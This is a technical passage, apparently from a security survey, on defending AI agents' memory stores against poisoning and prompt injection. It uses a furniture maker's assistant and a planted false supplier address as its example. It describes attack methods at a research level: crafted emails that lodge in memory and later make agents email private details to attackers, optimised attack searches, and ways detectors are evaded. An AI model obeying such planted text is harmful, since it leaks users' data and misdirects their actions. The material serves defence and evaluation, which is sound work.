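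Retrieval systems get little benefit from ordinary caching, however, because they often put the same document after different instructions, conversations or timestamps. *KV-Repurpose* (Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi, 2026) describes a system that reuses a document's saved numbers wherever the document appears. In one simulated workload, where a fifth of requests began the same way, the system found 63.9% of tokens in a 30-gigabyte cache, compared with 3.3% for the ordinary method.

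The numbers a server saves for a document can carry traces of whatever came before the document when the server computed them. Ikeda and colleagues put a sentence giving a person's name before a document, saved only the numbers for the part after that sentence, and reused them in a new request without the name. They tried 100 family names, three times each. The model reproduced 35 of the names at least once, and none when the original request had not contained a name. Both the original and the new request asked the model to say the name, which probably made it more likely to reappear.

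In a divided store, reusing saved numbers could let quarantined text past a filter that works perfectly. Suppose the furniture maker uses one model as both the main model and the quarantined reader. The reader processes the planted web page followed by Norvale's signed contract, and the server saves the numbers the model computed for the contract. When the main model later recalls the contract, the server loads those numbers. The filter has passed only verified text, but the numbers may carry traces of the web page.

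Ikeda and colleagues measured a leak of private information. It is unknown whether such traces could also make a model act on a planted instruction or use a false address. Their remedy, which should work against both threats, is for the server to compute a document's numbers in a separate request, with nothing before the document except a fixed system prompt. This requires an extra request the first time anyone uses the document. The reader and the main model should also have separate caches, or the company can run two different models, which normally can't share these numbers.

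Reuse can also make answers less accurate when a question requires combining several documents. On three tests of this kind, it lowered the model's scores from 0.71 to 0.60, from 0.80 to 0.50 and from 0.61 to 0.40. On a test with questions about single documents, the model scored 0.42 with or without reuse. An assistant that compares a contract with an invoice might therefore do better to process both afresh, which would also remove the integrity risk.

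### Cache hits that outsiders can time

A server answers sooner when it finds text in its cache. If several customers share the cache, one customer can send a text and learn from the delay whether another has recently used it. *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in delay on a retrieval system that reuses cached documents wherever they appear in the prompt. With about 16,000 tokens of context, the first token of the answer arrived after an average of 7,656 milliseconds if the document was in the cache and 8,120 if it wasn't. The difference was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin.

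They also used the delays to recover private text that another customer had placed in front of a shared document, one token at a time. Correct guesses shortened the wait by a median of about 104 milliseconds. The attack succeeded in all 65 tasks of this kind, but the researchers always included the right token in a list of 21 candidates, and a real attacker would often have to try many more.

Sun and colleagues propose three defences:

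- Separate caches for each customer. Nobody can then hit another customer's entries, but customers no longer share the work of processing public documents.
- Padding. The server lengthens private text to a multiple of its cache's block size, so that delays no longer reveal the exact length. With blocks of 16 tokens, this added less than 5 milliseconds on average. The attack's measurements of length used blocks of 256 tokens, for which the padding would average about 128 tokens and, at the delay per token that the paper reports, take around 17 milliseconds.
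- Constant work at the join. The server does the same amount of recalculation where private text meets a cached document, whether or not the two match what it saved earlier. This reduced the difference of 104 milliseconds to 9 in the opposite direction.

Sun and colleagues regard the remaining 9-millisecond difference as harmless. That may be true on a busy server, but an attacker can average many measurements, and the difference was 11 or 12 milliseconds in the same direction in four of the five steps the paper lists individually. Separate caches don't depend on making two delays look alike.

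*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) implements this kind of separation by including the customer's authenticated identity in the key the server uses to look up a cache entry. The paper confirmed the timing difference on two different model servers, so the problem isn't limited to one product. For a divided store, the key could also include the set's label, so that text the reader has processed never speeds up a request from the main model.

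In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that separating caches raised ordinary users' median wait for the first token by about 45% on a 14-billion-parameter model under moderate load, and several-fold on smaller models under heavier load. Their alternative keeps the cache shared and counts how many different continuations customers try after the same sensitive opening. Once there are too many, the server delays its whole output so that a cache hit looks like a miss. In tests, this reduced the success rate of three published attacks to roughly that of random guessing.

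Mirage relies on the attacker having to guess. Someone who planted a page about Norvale already knows its text and may only want to know whether the furniture maker's reader has processed it. On a server that reuses documents wherever they appear, the attacker needs to check only that one text, and so would probably stay below Mirage's limit. This is a small breach of confidentiality, but it would help the attacker learn which pages the assistant picks up. Separate caches prevent this check, so they seem worth the slower responses for any reader that processes untrusted pages.

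### Saved answers that bypass the store

A response cache saves whole answers. When a new question is similar enough to an old one, the software returns the old answer without running the model or searching the store, so the recall filter never runs.

Suppose the furniture maker lets a research assistant use unverified notes in its answers. In April someone asks it where Norvale takes orders, and the cache saves an answer with the false address. In May the purchasing assistant puts nearly the same question to the same cache and receives that answer as ordinary text. Integrity has failed even though the filter works and nobody approved the address. Confidentiality can fail too if the cache gives one employee an answer based on another's private files.

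The inheritance rule for derived items covers this case if the software also applies it to saved answers and withholds quarantined ones from an assistant limited to verified content. The cache should also check the user's permissions before it returns anything. As with key-value caches, hit times can reveal what other people have asked. Yan and Zhang report that their method of delaying output also works for response caches.

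Saved answers can also be out of date after the store changes. If the company approves the false address by mistake and withdraws it in June, an answer saved in May may still contain it. The software can record which items each answer used and delete the affected answers when someone withdraws an item. This doesn't work for an answer such as "There is no verified address for Norvale", which used no items but becomes wrong as soon as somebody approves the real address. The software can handle both cases by giving the verified set a version number and reusing an answer only while that number stays the same. However, each change to the set then discards many answers that are still correct, so a company that approves items all day would get little use out of the cache.

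## Testing whether the separation holds

A missing filter, a shared word count and a carelessly written error message each let quarantined content change what the main model or the user receives. A tester can look for all three by running the same request twice with different quarantined content and comparing the results. This doesn't show what a determined attacker could achieve or whether the assistant is still useful, so a full test also includes attacks and ordinary tasks.

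### The paired-run test

Suppose the furniture maker wants to test the request "Send Norvale the order for the next quarter". The test has five steps:

1. Copy the store to a separate system. Replace the email and payment tools with stand-ins that only record what the assistant tried to do.
2. Fix everything except the quarantined set. This includes the wording of the request, the verified set, the model's version and settings, the clock, the replies of outside tools and the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. Rebuild the indexes and empty the caches before each run, so that the first can't affect the second.
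3. Run the request with one quarantined set, $Q$, and then with another, $Q'$.
4. Compare the runs in the order in which data moves through the system: identifiers of the recalled items, their scores, the full prompts that reach the main model, its tool calls and its replies.
5. Trace the earliest difference to its cause, fix it and start again.

The earliest difference narrows down the cause. If the identifiers match but the scores don't, the two sets probably share word statistics, which might change the order of results for another request. If recall matches but the prompts differ, quarantined content has entered the prompt another way, perhaps through an error message or a startup file. If the prompts are identical but the tool calls differ, the cause is either the model's randomness or something below the level of text, such as a reused key-value cache.

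One pair of runs tests only one change, so the tester needs several versions of $Q'$:

| Change to the quarantined set | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|
| Add one note that closely matches the request | A search route without a filter |
| Add notes until they outrank every verified item | Filtering after ranking |
| Add many pages that contain one word of the request | Shared word counts |
| Add a copy of a verified item | Removal of duplicates across the two sets |
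| Fill the set to its limit | Quota errors that reach the main model |
| Add a document that makes the reader fail | Error messages that differ from an empty result |

A difference between the two runs counts as a failure only if it affects something the design protects. TMA-NM lets untrusted memories influence answers, so a tester would compare only its actions. PerMIT's theorem on reasoning applies only if the user sees the same displays and makes the same decisions in both runs. A tester can avoid this limitation by replacing the user with a script that refuses every request. The main model should then receive the same replies in both runs, even though the gate displayed different text.

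Testers can't detect such a failure from a log of one run or rule it out with a proof about single runs. Jiang and colleagues point out that the properties Louck checked for TMA-NM concern single runs and don't establish anything about pairs. A model checker could handle pairs, but only if its model represents both runs at once.

### When the model varies from run to run

Many commercial models give different answers to the same prompt even with a fixed seed, but most of the comparison doesn't depend on the model. The tester can check for an exact match in everything up to and including the first prompt. If the two prompts are identical, no quarantined text has influenced the model up to that point.

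For later steps, the tester can replace the live model with a script that makes the same tool calls in both runs. Ouyang and Hou script their attacks this way, so their results are bit-for-bit reproducible. This tests whether the surrounding software enforces its rules, but doesn't measure how often an attack would mislead a real model.

That still requires many live runs. The tester alternates between the two quarantined sets and counts how often the order goes to the wrong address under each. Comparing two batches that use the same quarantined set also helps, because it shows how much the model varies by itself. Suppose there are 100 runs with the planted note and 100 without it, and three orders go to the wrong address, all with the note. If the note had no effect, all three would still fall in that half about 12% of the time. With five such orders, the figure is about 3%. An exact comparison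 of prompts can find the same fault with a single pair of runs.

### A proven policy with a bug

In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) tested a policy that marks a session as tainted once the agent reads email or recalls a tainted memory, and then blocks every tool that sends data out. They proved that the policy stops their attack, and the attack never succeeded in their tests. When Jiang and colleagues ran the same code with the model GLM-5, two of 20 attacks succeeded with each of two memory designs.

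The code kept two records of whether a session was trusted. The tool that searches email updated one, while the tool that sends email checked the other. All four successful attacks showed this mismatch. The program therefore didn't follow the policy, although the proof about that policy was still correct. It isn't clear from the logs that a poisoned memory triggered the sending, so the bug may have let through an ordinary prompt injection instead.

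A tester could probably have found this bug without an attack. The assistant had two tools for reading email and three for sending it, which makes six combinations. For each combination, a scripted model could have called the reading tool and then the sending tool, and checked that the software blocked the second call. The same approach works for a divided store if the script covers every way of writing to the store, including imports, summaries and learned skills.

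### Attacks spread over several sessions

Paired runs cover only the planted content that a tester thinks of. Trojan Hippo Bench is the most relevant public test against an attacker who keeps trying. It simulates an email assistant with memory. The attacker can email the user but has no direct access to the assistant's instructions or memory store.

In the first stage, the assistant reads a crafted email and something from it ends up in memory. The second stage comes after some harmless sessions, when the user mentions something sensitive about finances, health, law, taxes or identity, such as stating their income while asking for tax advice. The attack succeeds if the assistant emails all the personal details in that message to the attacker.

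Das and colleagues use an automated search to write these emails. In each round, a language model proposes eight variants, the software tries each on the assistant, and another model scores the results from 1 to 10. The best variants carry over to the next round, for up to 40 rounds. The search uses one practice case per topic. They then test the winning email three times on each of four new cases with different names and wording. Across five topics, this gives 60 attempts for each reported rate.

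After 100 harmless sessions, attacks on undefended assistants succeeded in 80% to 100% of attempts with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15% to 85% with GPT-5-mini, depending on the memory design. Success depended heavily on the order of the sessions and did not decline steadily as their number grew. Das and colleagues shuffled the harmless sessions in 20 trials with Gemini and a memory that simply keeps the recent conversation. Every attack succeeded in 14 trials, but far fewer succeeded in the other six. A test with one fixed history could therefore make the same system look either safe or highly vulnerable.

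Tuning the attack to its target also matters. Das and colleagues took emails that the search had optimised against GPT-5-mini and used them unchanged on GPT-5. The attack's success rate fell only from 80% to 70% with one memory design, but from 85% to zero with another, which uses Mem0. GPT-5 may be that resistant when it uses Mem0, but the emails may also have been poorly suited to it. A company that tests its own system with published attack texts faces the same uncertainty.

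Longer sequences reveal other failures. Yang and colleagues built 31 sequences of 5 to 60 sessions that mix office work, travel, banking and Slack, all with one shared memory, so a false fact from a travel task can cause harm in a banking task. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,227 cases that include two harder kinds of poisoning: sets of records that are harmless separately but harmful together, and records that stay dormant until a certain context activates them. Checks made when records were written to memory greatly reduced attacks that used a single record, but they did not reliably stop either of the harder kinds.

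In the furniture maker's case, one web page could say that Norvale now sells through a partner firm, and another could give the partner's ordering address. Testers should submit the two pages to the gate at different times, because a colleague might approve each without noticing that together they would send orders meant for Norvale to that address.

### Measuring the write and its effect separately

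An attack can fail because the system never stored the poison, because it never retrieved it, or because the model ignored it. MPBench, the benchmark by Dash and colleagues, measures storage separately from the two later stages. It contains 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless examples for counting false alarms. The attacks are of six kinds and are set in seven kinds of task, such as email, web browsing and running code.

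In each attack case, the agent first does a task that exposes it to poisoned text. A judge model then checks whether the planted instruction or a paraphrase of it is in memory. If so, a new session begins with a related question, and the judge checks whether the agent's response follows the instruction.

The Norvale note resembles the attacks that present a false fact as ordinary business information. Of the two agents in the study, OpenClaw stored 8.33% of these attacks and acted on 5.93% of those it stored, while HERMES stored 64.5% and acted on 42.12% of those. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of about 0.5% for OpenClaw and 27% for HERMES. HERMES loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches memory only when the model starts a search. OpenClaw stored far more of another kind of attack, triggered when the user says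 something like "yes", but acted on only about one in seven of those it stored.

A tester would have to change MPBench in two ways to use it on a divided store. First, MPBench counts any poisoned entry in memory as a successful attack, but a divided store keeps poison in quarantine on purpose, so only poison labeled as verified should count. Second, the tester would have to change how the poisoned text is delivered. In the email, Slack and web cases, MPBench places the text next to the user's request, labeled as external data, instead of having a tool fetch it. Software that assigns origin labels by channel might record this text as the user's own, and the test would then report a failure that real emails wouldn't cause. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that this delivery is a simplification and that they used only one model, GPT-OSS-120B.

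*MemoryGraft* (2025) measures the stage in between with the poisoned retrieval proportion, which is the share of poisoned items among everything the system retrieves over a set of queries. In a divided store, this should be zero for anything that reaches the main model. However, it is also zero when planted notes have crowded out every verified one and recall returns nothing, so the tester should also compare the recalled items with those from a clean store.

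### Laundering and promotion trials

To test for laundering, the tester plants an item labelled as quarantined and has the assistant summarise it, pass it through a trusted tool or find several copies of it. After every step, the tester compares the result's label with the one the inheritance rule requires. Checking only for harmful actions would miss most failures, since laundered memories often do no immediate harm. Chains of five or more steps are worth including because the links between items can weaken with each step.

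The results should list each attack route separately. Ouyang and Hou describe three families of attack, and they consider the easiest to stop to be the one in which the poison comes from a writer whose key the system doesn't recognise. Averaging the results for that family with those for attacks through derived items would make a system that checks only signatures look better than it is.

A promotion trial tests the gate by having reviewers judge a mixture of poisoned and harmless items without knowing which is which. The tester records their decisions and how long each took. If half of the items are poisoned, reviewers will be more alert than they would be at work, where nearly everything is harmless. A slower but more realistic method is to slip a few known poisoned items into the normal stream of requests over several weeks. This is safe only if the software blocks any real use of those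 items.

The poisoned items should include ordinary false facts as well as planted commands. Dash and colleagues tested four injection detectors. The best one caught 84% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as commands or repetition, but only 43% of those that looked like legitimate content. A gate tested only on planted commands may have a similar gap.

In a community gate, a poisoned item can also go unpromoted because too few agents saw it. Jiang and colleagues had agents work one after another, so only later agents could review an entry. In a community of 12 with a quorum of 10, an entry from the fifth agent has at most seven reviewers, so it can't be promoted even if it is harmless. A disputed entry couldn't be cleared in that community either, because clearing takes 20 acceptances. The tester should count only items that had enough possible reviewers, and submit harmless items at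 the same points in the sequence for comparison.

### Judging whole sequences

Checks of individual steps can miss slow attacks. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher describes work with Hadis Karimipour at the University of Calgary that examined 2,614 simulated attack sequences of four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Some attacks were hard to distinguish from normal behaviour through much of the interaction. Slow drift and backdoor triggers in particular could escape checks of individual steps until their effects appeared later. The account supports the argument for long tests, but it gives no detection rates, so it doesn't show how much they help.

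Checking only the final outcome isn't enough either. According to *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026), other evaluations have found that systems with the same outcome can differ in what they do before reaching it. Two assistants might both send the order to Norvale's real address, but one may also have saved the false address in its ordering skill. A test that ends with the order would give both the same score, although the assistant that saved the false address will probably fail next quarter.

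For each sequence, the tester should record the first unauthorised label, the first time poisoned text reached the main model, the first harmful action and the final state of the store. Each sequence counts as one attempt, however many sessions it has. Even a defence that fails at only 1% of steps, independently each time, will fail at least once in 39% of 50-step sequences.

Sequences are less useful for blocking attacks in operation. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested one warning sign, an agent reading its memory just before it sends something. The sign separated attacks from harmless runs well, scoring 0.956 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But harmless agents that rely on memory also read it before sending, and the paper concludes that the sign can't justify blocking by itself. The furniture maker's assistant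 would trigger it with every hinge order. These false alarms aren't a problem in a test, because the tester knows which sequences contain poison.

### Harmless tasks and the measures to report

The test needs harmless tasks, including some that depend on quarantined facts, because a system that never uses its memory would pass every attack trial. Das and colleagues use seven kinds of harmless task, which they call flows. One needs only facts that the user supplied. Another requires the assistant to recall something from a session in which it read the inbox, and a third requires a reply based on such a memory. For the furniture maker, suitable tasks would be comparing suppliers from saved web pages and ordering from an address in the contract archive that nobody has approved yet. The assistant should ask for approval of the address and then place the order.

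Five measures cover most of what a company needs to know:

| Measure | Definition | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Sequences in which the attacker's effect occurred, divided by sequences attempted | Counting each session as a separate attempt |
| Wrongful quarantine | Harmless items with a right to the verified label that ended up in quarantine, divided by all such items | Counting true items that nobody has vouched for |
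| Missed poison | Poisoned items that the gate accepted, divided by those it judged | Dividing by all planted items, including those that never reached the gate |
| Task utility | Harmless tasks completed, divided by those attempted, for each kind of task | Giving only an overall average |
| Approvals per user | Approval requests per user in a fixed period | Leaving out requests that the user refused |

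An overall average can hide the complete loss of one kind of task. Das and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean. For $k$ kinds of task with completion rates $u_1,\dots,u_k$, it is

$$\text{HM}=\frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} 1/u_i}$$

and it counts as zero if any rate is zero. With Gemini and ordinary retrieval, the policy that blocks sending had an arithmetic mean of 71% and a harmonic mean of zero. These are roughly the figures for a system that does five of the seven kinds of task perfectly and two not at all. A company that never needs those two could still use it, so the separate rates are more informative than either mean.

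The test should also count the gate's wrongful refusals, but a rate per request understates how many tasks fail. If the gate wrongly refuses one request in ten, about 27% of tasks that need three approvals will fail. Jiang and colleagues caution that their counts of gate activity measure neither the share of tasks interrupted by an approval request nor the time a person would spend reviewing. A company can measure both only with its own employees.

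### Reading a zero

When no attack succeeds in a test, the true success rate may still be above zero. For no successes in $n$ independent attempts, a common formula (the Wilson interval) gives the 95% upper limit as

$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2},\qquad z=1.96$$

This is roughly the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result.

| Successful attacks | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 16% |
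| 0 of 60 | 6.0% |
| 0 of 192 | 2.0% |
| 0 of 1,000 | 0.4% |

Louck's result of no successes in 192 attempts against TMA-NM is thus consistent with a success rate of up to 2.0%. Jiang and colleagues use the exact method for their simulations, which gives slightly different limits, such as 17% for no successes in 20 attempts. Even a 2% rate matters if attackers can easily try many times. An attacker who sends 100 emails, each with an independent 2% chance of success, succeeds at least once 87% of the time.

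The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, and in these benchmarks they often aren't. The 60 attempts behind each Trojan Hippo figure use only five attack emails, one per topic. If all 12 attempts with the same email had the same outcome, a zero would be based on only five independent results, and the upper limit would be 43% instead of 6%. The real limit is between the two, so adding new attack texts improves a test more than repeating old ones.

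Recording zero successful attacks is also weak evidence that a defence works if the same attacks never succeed against the undefended system. If attacks succeed against the undefended system with probability $p_0$, a defence that does nothing would show no successes in $n$ attempts with probability $(1-p_0)^n$. With 20 attempts, that probability is about 12% when $p_0$ is 10% and 100% when $p_0$ is zero.

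### PerMIT's results on Trojan Hippo

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on four main models with 20 attack cases for each configuration, four for each of the five topics. They placed the poisoned email in the quarantined set and then started a session on a sensitive topic. They let the assistant act freely, and they also had the quarantined reader fill in an email address and tried to pass the result directly to the email tool. The second method was harsher than the original benchmark in that it didn't depend on the main model deciding to send anything. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's address reached the email tool.

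In the table, "undefended" means an ordinary retrieval memory without a defence. Utility is the harmonic mean over the seven kinds of task, from 0 to 100. The verifiers were the main model itself and two small Qwen models.

| Main model | Undefended ASR | PerMIT ASR, gate accepts everything | PerMIT ASR, each model verifier | Undefended utility | PerMIT utility with model verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
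| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 82 | 77–90 |
| GLM-5 | 10% | 10% | 0% | 67 | 77–87 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80% | 10% | 0% | 54 | 50–89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 99 | 73–80 |

Each zero in the table is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to 16%, or higher if cases on the same topic tend to have similar outcomes. The zeros for Claude Sonnet 4.6 don't show whether PerMIT works, because no attack on that model succeeded with any of the undefended memory designs. With GLM-5, only two of 20 attacks succeeded without a defence, so a drop to zero could easily be due to chance.

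The results for Kimi K2.5 are much stronger. Attacks succeeded in 16 of 20 undefended attempts and in none with any of the verifiers. In a further test on Gemma 4 31B, the success rate fell from 60% to zero. These differences are far too large to be chance, so PerMIT as a whole very likely stops most of these particular attacks.

The verifiers' contribution is less clear. Over the four models in the table, the gate that accepted everything let through four attacks in 80, and each type of verifier let through none. If the gate made no difference, all four successes would still occur with the accept-everything gate about 6% of the time. In some attacks, the verifier received no harmful text because the reader returned a clean value or refused to follow the attack. The trials with verifiers also included an extra summary and approval step, so the gate wasn't the only difference.

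The comparison with undefended retrieval has a similar problem, because PerMIT replaces the search method as well as adding a gate. Its reader seems to be better than ordinary retrieval for some models. With Kimi K2.5, utility rose from 54 to 90 even when the gate accepted everything, but with GPT-5.4 it fell from 99 to 86. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two effects would require testing the same reader without the gate, which they didn't do. The figures therefore don't show how much the separation itself lowers utility.

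They also did not search for attack texts that could get past the live verifiers, and they name this as an open question. Das and colleagues' search could test this if it rewarded each variant that the verifier accepted. For the furniture maker, the variants should be false supplier addresses instead of instructions to forward private messages.

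## Combining separation with other defences and weighing the cost

An assistant whose divided store passes every test can still send the hinge order to a stranger. A link on a web page might fill the assistant's input box with an attacker's text, which the software then labels as the user's. The colleague might approve the false Norvale address without phoning anyone. Or an intruder might take over Norvale's real mailbox and announce a new ordering address, which an employee who recognises the sender types into memory. In the mailbox case, every label is correct even though the address came from an attacker.

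Other defences can catch some of these failures if they use evidence other than the label.

### Screening text before the system stores it

A write-time screen reads each candidate memory and decides whether to keep it. *When Agents Remember Too Much* describes one called AM-Sentry, with three levels of strictness. At the lowest level, a language model only decides whether the text might be useful later. At the middle level, it gives four scores from 0 to 1: usefulness $u$, reliability $r$, how well it can identify the origin $o$, and a type score $t$ that is highest for instructions. Ordinary software then stores the text if

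$$0.6u+0.4r>0.4\quad\text{and}\quad t(1-o)<0.6$$

The false Norvale address would probably pass. Contact details have a $t$ of only 0.1, so the second condition holds even when the origin is unknown ($o=0$). If the model rates an ordering address as essential ($u=1$), the first condition holds however unreliable the source is. The formula rejects instructions from unknown sources, but the Norvale note contains no instructions.

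The strictest level uses seven scores. The software rejects any text that scores badly for potential harm, and combines the other six scores into a weighted average. A second model then checks the scores and the source for signs that planted text misled the first model.

The researchers tested 16 attacks, sent by email and calendar invitation, on five memory systems and four models, with five repeats. Each agent started with memories of a simulated work week. Without a defence, the agents stored about 98% of the planted texts, and about 60% of the attacks took effect. The defence's middle level let in at least 70% of the planted texts with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The strictest level let in an average of 15% with three hosted models but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that handled the long checklist badly.

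These figures are for planted texts that politely state false facts. Simpler detectors do much worse on such texts than on ones that give commands. GPT-5.4-mini, when asked to look for prompt injection, caught 85% of the texts that gave commands and 6% of the polite ones.

Adjusting the scoring threshold would hardly have helped the two judges that Sunil and colleagues tested. The first judge rejected every memory and gave none a score above 0.4, so any threshold above that leaves the memory store empty. The second accepted dozens of poisoned memories. It gave exactly 1.0 to everything it accepted and between 0.28 and 0.40 to everything it rejected, so moving the threshold between 0.40 and 1.0 changes nothing, and lowering it further only adds memories that scored lower.

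The scores reflected the judge's confidence, which an attacker can raise by giving a plausible reason. Sunil and colleagues suggest checking a claimed change against a database that nobody can alter. This is closer to promotion by an independent source than to tuning.

### Screening what the system retrieves

Screening at retrieval can also take the user's request into account. AM-Sentry's retrieval screen has a model read each retrieved memory alongside the request. The screen drops memories that are irrelevant, contradict trusted information, make unverifiable claims from an untrusted outsider, or contain instructions from an untrusted source.

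With this screen and the strictest write policy, attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time on each of the three hosted models and 20% on Llama. The screen seems to have helped Llama, which had stored 77% of the planted texts. Its contribution on the other models is harder to see, because the write policy alone had let in 15% of the planted texts and some stored poison never takes effect. On A-Mem, one of the five memory systems, the stricter settings lowered an answer-accuracy score by 0.01 to 0.04 on some models. None of the attackers adapted their texts to the defence.

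Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, take a different approach and look first at who wrote the retrieved records and when. Their detector calculates three numbers for each batch of retrieved records, all between 0 and 1:

- the share of pairs of records written close together in time
- one minus the number of different writers divided by the number of records
- the largest share of records with the same context tag, such as a session name.

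A weighted sum of these numbers gives the batch a score. If three of four records come from one account within seconds and share a session, the numbers are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.75, and the detector flags the batch without calling a language model. A batch that passes goes to a model that judges each record. The designers set that judge's threshold from $N$ clean batches by a method called conformal prediction, which limits how often the judge flags a clean batch:

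$$\Pr(\text{judge flags a clean batch})\le \alpha+\frac{1}{N+1}=0.05+\frac{1}{31}\approx 8.2\%$$

The trial covered 48 combinations of four models, three retrieval methods and four datasets, with 30 clean and 60 poisoned batches for each combination. On average, the judge alone caught 38% of poisoned batches, and the detector that used only times, writers and tags caught 99%. The full system, which adds the judge to that detector, also caught 99%, so the judge did not raise the average detection rate in these trials. The full system made 67.8% fewer judge calls than a system that judges every record.

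False alarms averaged 9.6%. *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) states in its abstract that the system stays within the 8.2% limit, but the formula covers only the judge. The first detector has its own threshold, which about 5% of clean batches exceed by design, so the detector and judge together could flag around 13%.

MemShield works only when at least two of the retrieved records are poisoned. It therefore doesn't cover a single false note about Norvale, but it does cover three false directory entries saved in the same minute. When attackers spread out their writes by varying the writers, times and tags all at once, MemShield caught only 47% of batches.

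A personal assistant would probably trigger it constantly. Four legitimate notes from one afternoon of research have the same writer, the same session and nearly the same time, so they score 1, 0.75 and 1, higher than the poisoned batch in the example. Recording the website as the writer would help, but the times and the session would still match.

### Comparing memories with each other

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) checks for retrieved memories that lead to a different conclusion from the rest. For each memory, the model writes out how that memory bears on the request, and the software reduces the reasoning to a chain of entities and relations. The software discards memories whose chains differ too much from the others. It also stores each rejected chain as a "lesson", and if the agent's next plan resembles one, the agent must reconsider before acting.

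The headline reduction of more than 95% in attack success applies to an early stage of the attack. On an agent for hospital records, the share of attacks that got through retrieval fell from 100% to about 2% or less, while the final success rate fell from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and the retrieval method. On a question-answering task, the final success rate fell from between 28% and 54% to between 18% and 43%. Against an attack like MINJA, it fell from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama 3.1 8B.

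The effect on harmless requests varied just as widely. With GPT-4o-mini and one retrieval method, accuracy rose from 63.0% to 76.7% on the questions but fell from 83.0% to 71.3% on the hospital records.

In one configuration of A-MemGuard, raising the number of retrieved memories from two to eight reduced final attack success from 42% to 4%. Sunil and colleagues had found that retrieving more records made attacks more successful. Both results make sense if the extra records are mostly genuine. A-MemGuard can then compare each record with a larger genuine majority, whereas an agent that makes no such comparison has more chances to read a poisoned record.

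This only works, though, if there is a majority and it is honest. In March the company had no other note on where Norvale takes orders, and three planted directories would have outnumbered a single contract. *When Agents Remember Too Much* raises the related objection that a store of separate facts often contains no comparable lines of reasoning. MemShield looks for groups of entries and A-MemGuard looks for isolated ones, so their blind spots are nearly opposite, but both miss a single false address that nothing contradicts.

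### Checking the action

An address can reach the email tool by many routes, but it always has to appear there as a recipient. Software can check recipients at that point without tracing how the address got into the model's context.

Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested a defence that filters what an agent recalls from memory. The attack plants a fake compliance memo in a document collection. The agent reads it and saves its rule that all outgoing email must also go to an external auditor, whose address belongs to the attacker. After two harmless sessions, the user asks for a project status email. The defence lets the agent recall the rule but first removes forwarding instructions and any email address the user hasn't typed in the current message. It reduced attack success from 100% to zero on three models, with 40 runs each. An attacker could get round it by encoding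 the address, and it did not cover addresses the agent read directly in documents.

This exact rule would be inconvenient for the furniture maker because the colleague never types Norvale's address. The email tool could instead accept any recipient in the verified set, much as the action rules of TMA-NM and PerMIT do. But then the check would have the same weakness as the store, because the false address would pass if someone had promoted it.

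The check becomes more independent if it also uses the company's record of past orders. The first order to any new address could require a phone call to the number in the signed contract. This would catch the mislabelled address, the wrongly approved one and the one from Norvale's hijacked mailbox, and would require only one call per new address.

Ordinary software has to enforce such a rule, because an instruction in the prompt doesn't work on every model. Leong added an instruction to the system prompt to ignore email policies found in memory and to write only to addresses the user had specified. GPT-5.1 never emailed the attacker in 50 runs, but GPT-4.1-mini did in all 50.

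Like TMA-NM, such a check leaves the assistant's answers unprotected.

### Monitoring what happened

Monitoring software searches the agent's logs for signs of an attack. A memory read followed by an outgoing message is not a reliable sign, because harmless emails often follow the same sequence. In Leong's companion work on the same kind of runs, detectors that looked for this sequence raised false alarms in 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless cases across 13 models. At those rates, an office whose assistant sends 200 harmless emails a month would get between 49 and 115 false alarms, and people would soon stop reading them.

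Watching only outgoing email also misses poisoned memories that have not yet affected an email. Leong asked GPT-5.4 to draft an email without supplying its content or asking for it to be sent. The model had stored the forwarding rule in all 40 runs, but it sent nothing. When Leong supplied the content and asked for the email to be sent, the model included the attacker as a recipient in all 20 runs. Monitoring should therefore also search the memory store for entries such as forwarding rules and new addresses for existing suppliers. Such entries are rarer than emails based on memory, so checking for them should cause fewer false alarms, though this remains to be tested.

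### What several layers add up to

Suppose that three layers miss 10%, 20% and 30% of attacks. If their errors are independent, the share that gets past all three is

$$0.1\times0.2\times0.3=0.006=0.6\%$$

If the attacks that defeat the best layer also defeat the other two, 10% of attacks succeed and the two weaker layers add no protection. The share can't be higher, because every successful attack has to get past the best layer.

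Partial overlap is more likely. Suppose 5% of attacks defeat all three layers because they contain only a plausible false fact, and the layers err independently on the other 95%. To keep the same overall miss rates, they must miss about 5.3%, 15.8% and 26.3% of those remaining attacks. The total is then

$$0.05+0.95\times0.053\times0.158\times0.263\approx 5.2\%$$

This is nearly nine times the figure for independent errors. An attacker who can test texts on a copy of the system will also choose the kind that gets through, so the average over all attacks may understate the risk.

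If three layers of defence each block 5% of harmless items, together they block 14.3% when their errors are independent, but only 5% when they always block the same items. Adding a layer that relies on different evidence stops more attacks, but it may also interrupt more legitimate work.

### Which layers share weaknesses

Leong's main experiment shows how large the overlap can be. Leong tested six defences separately on nine models with downloadable weights, running each combination of defence and model 40 times. The table leaves out two models whose results Leong could not reproduce later.

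| Defence | What it examines or changes | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.6% |
| Relevance filter | The user's request | 100% |
| Injection filter | The user's request | 100% |
| Injection filter on documents | Each retrieved document | 100% |
| Small model as judge | Each retrieved document | 100% |
| Security rules in the prompt | The main model's instructions | 100% |
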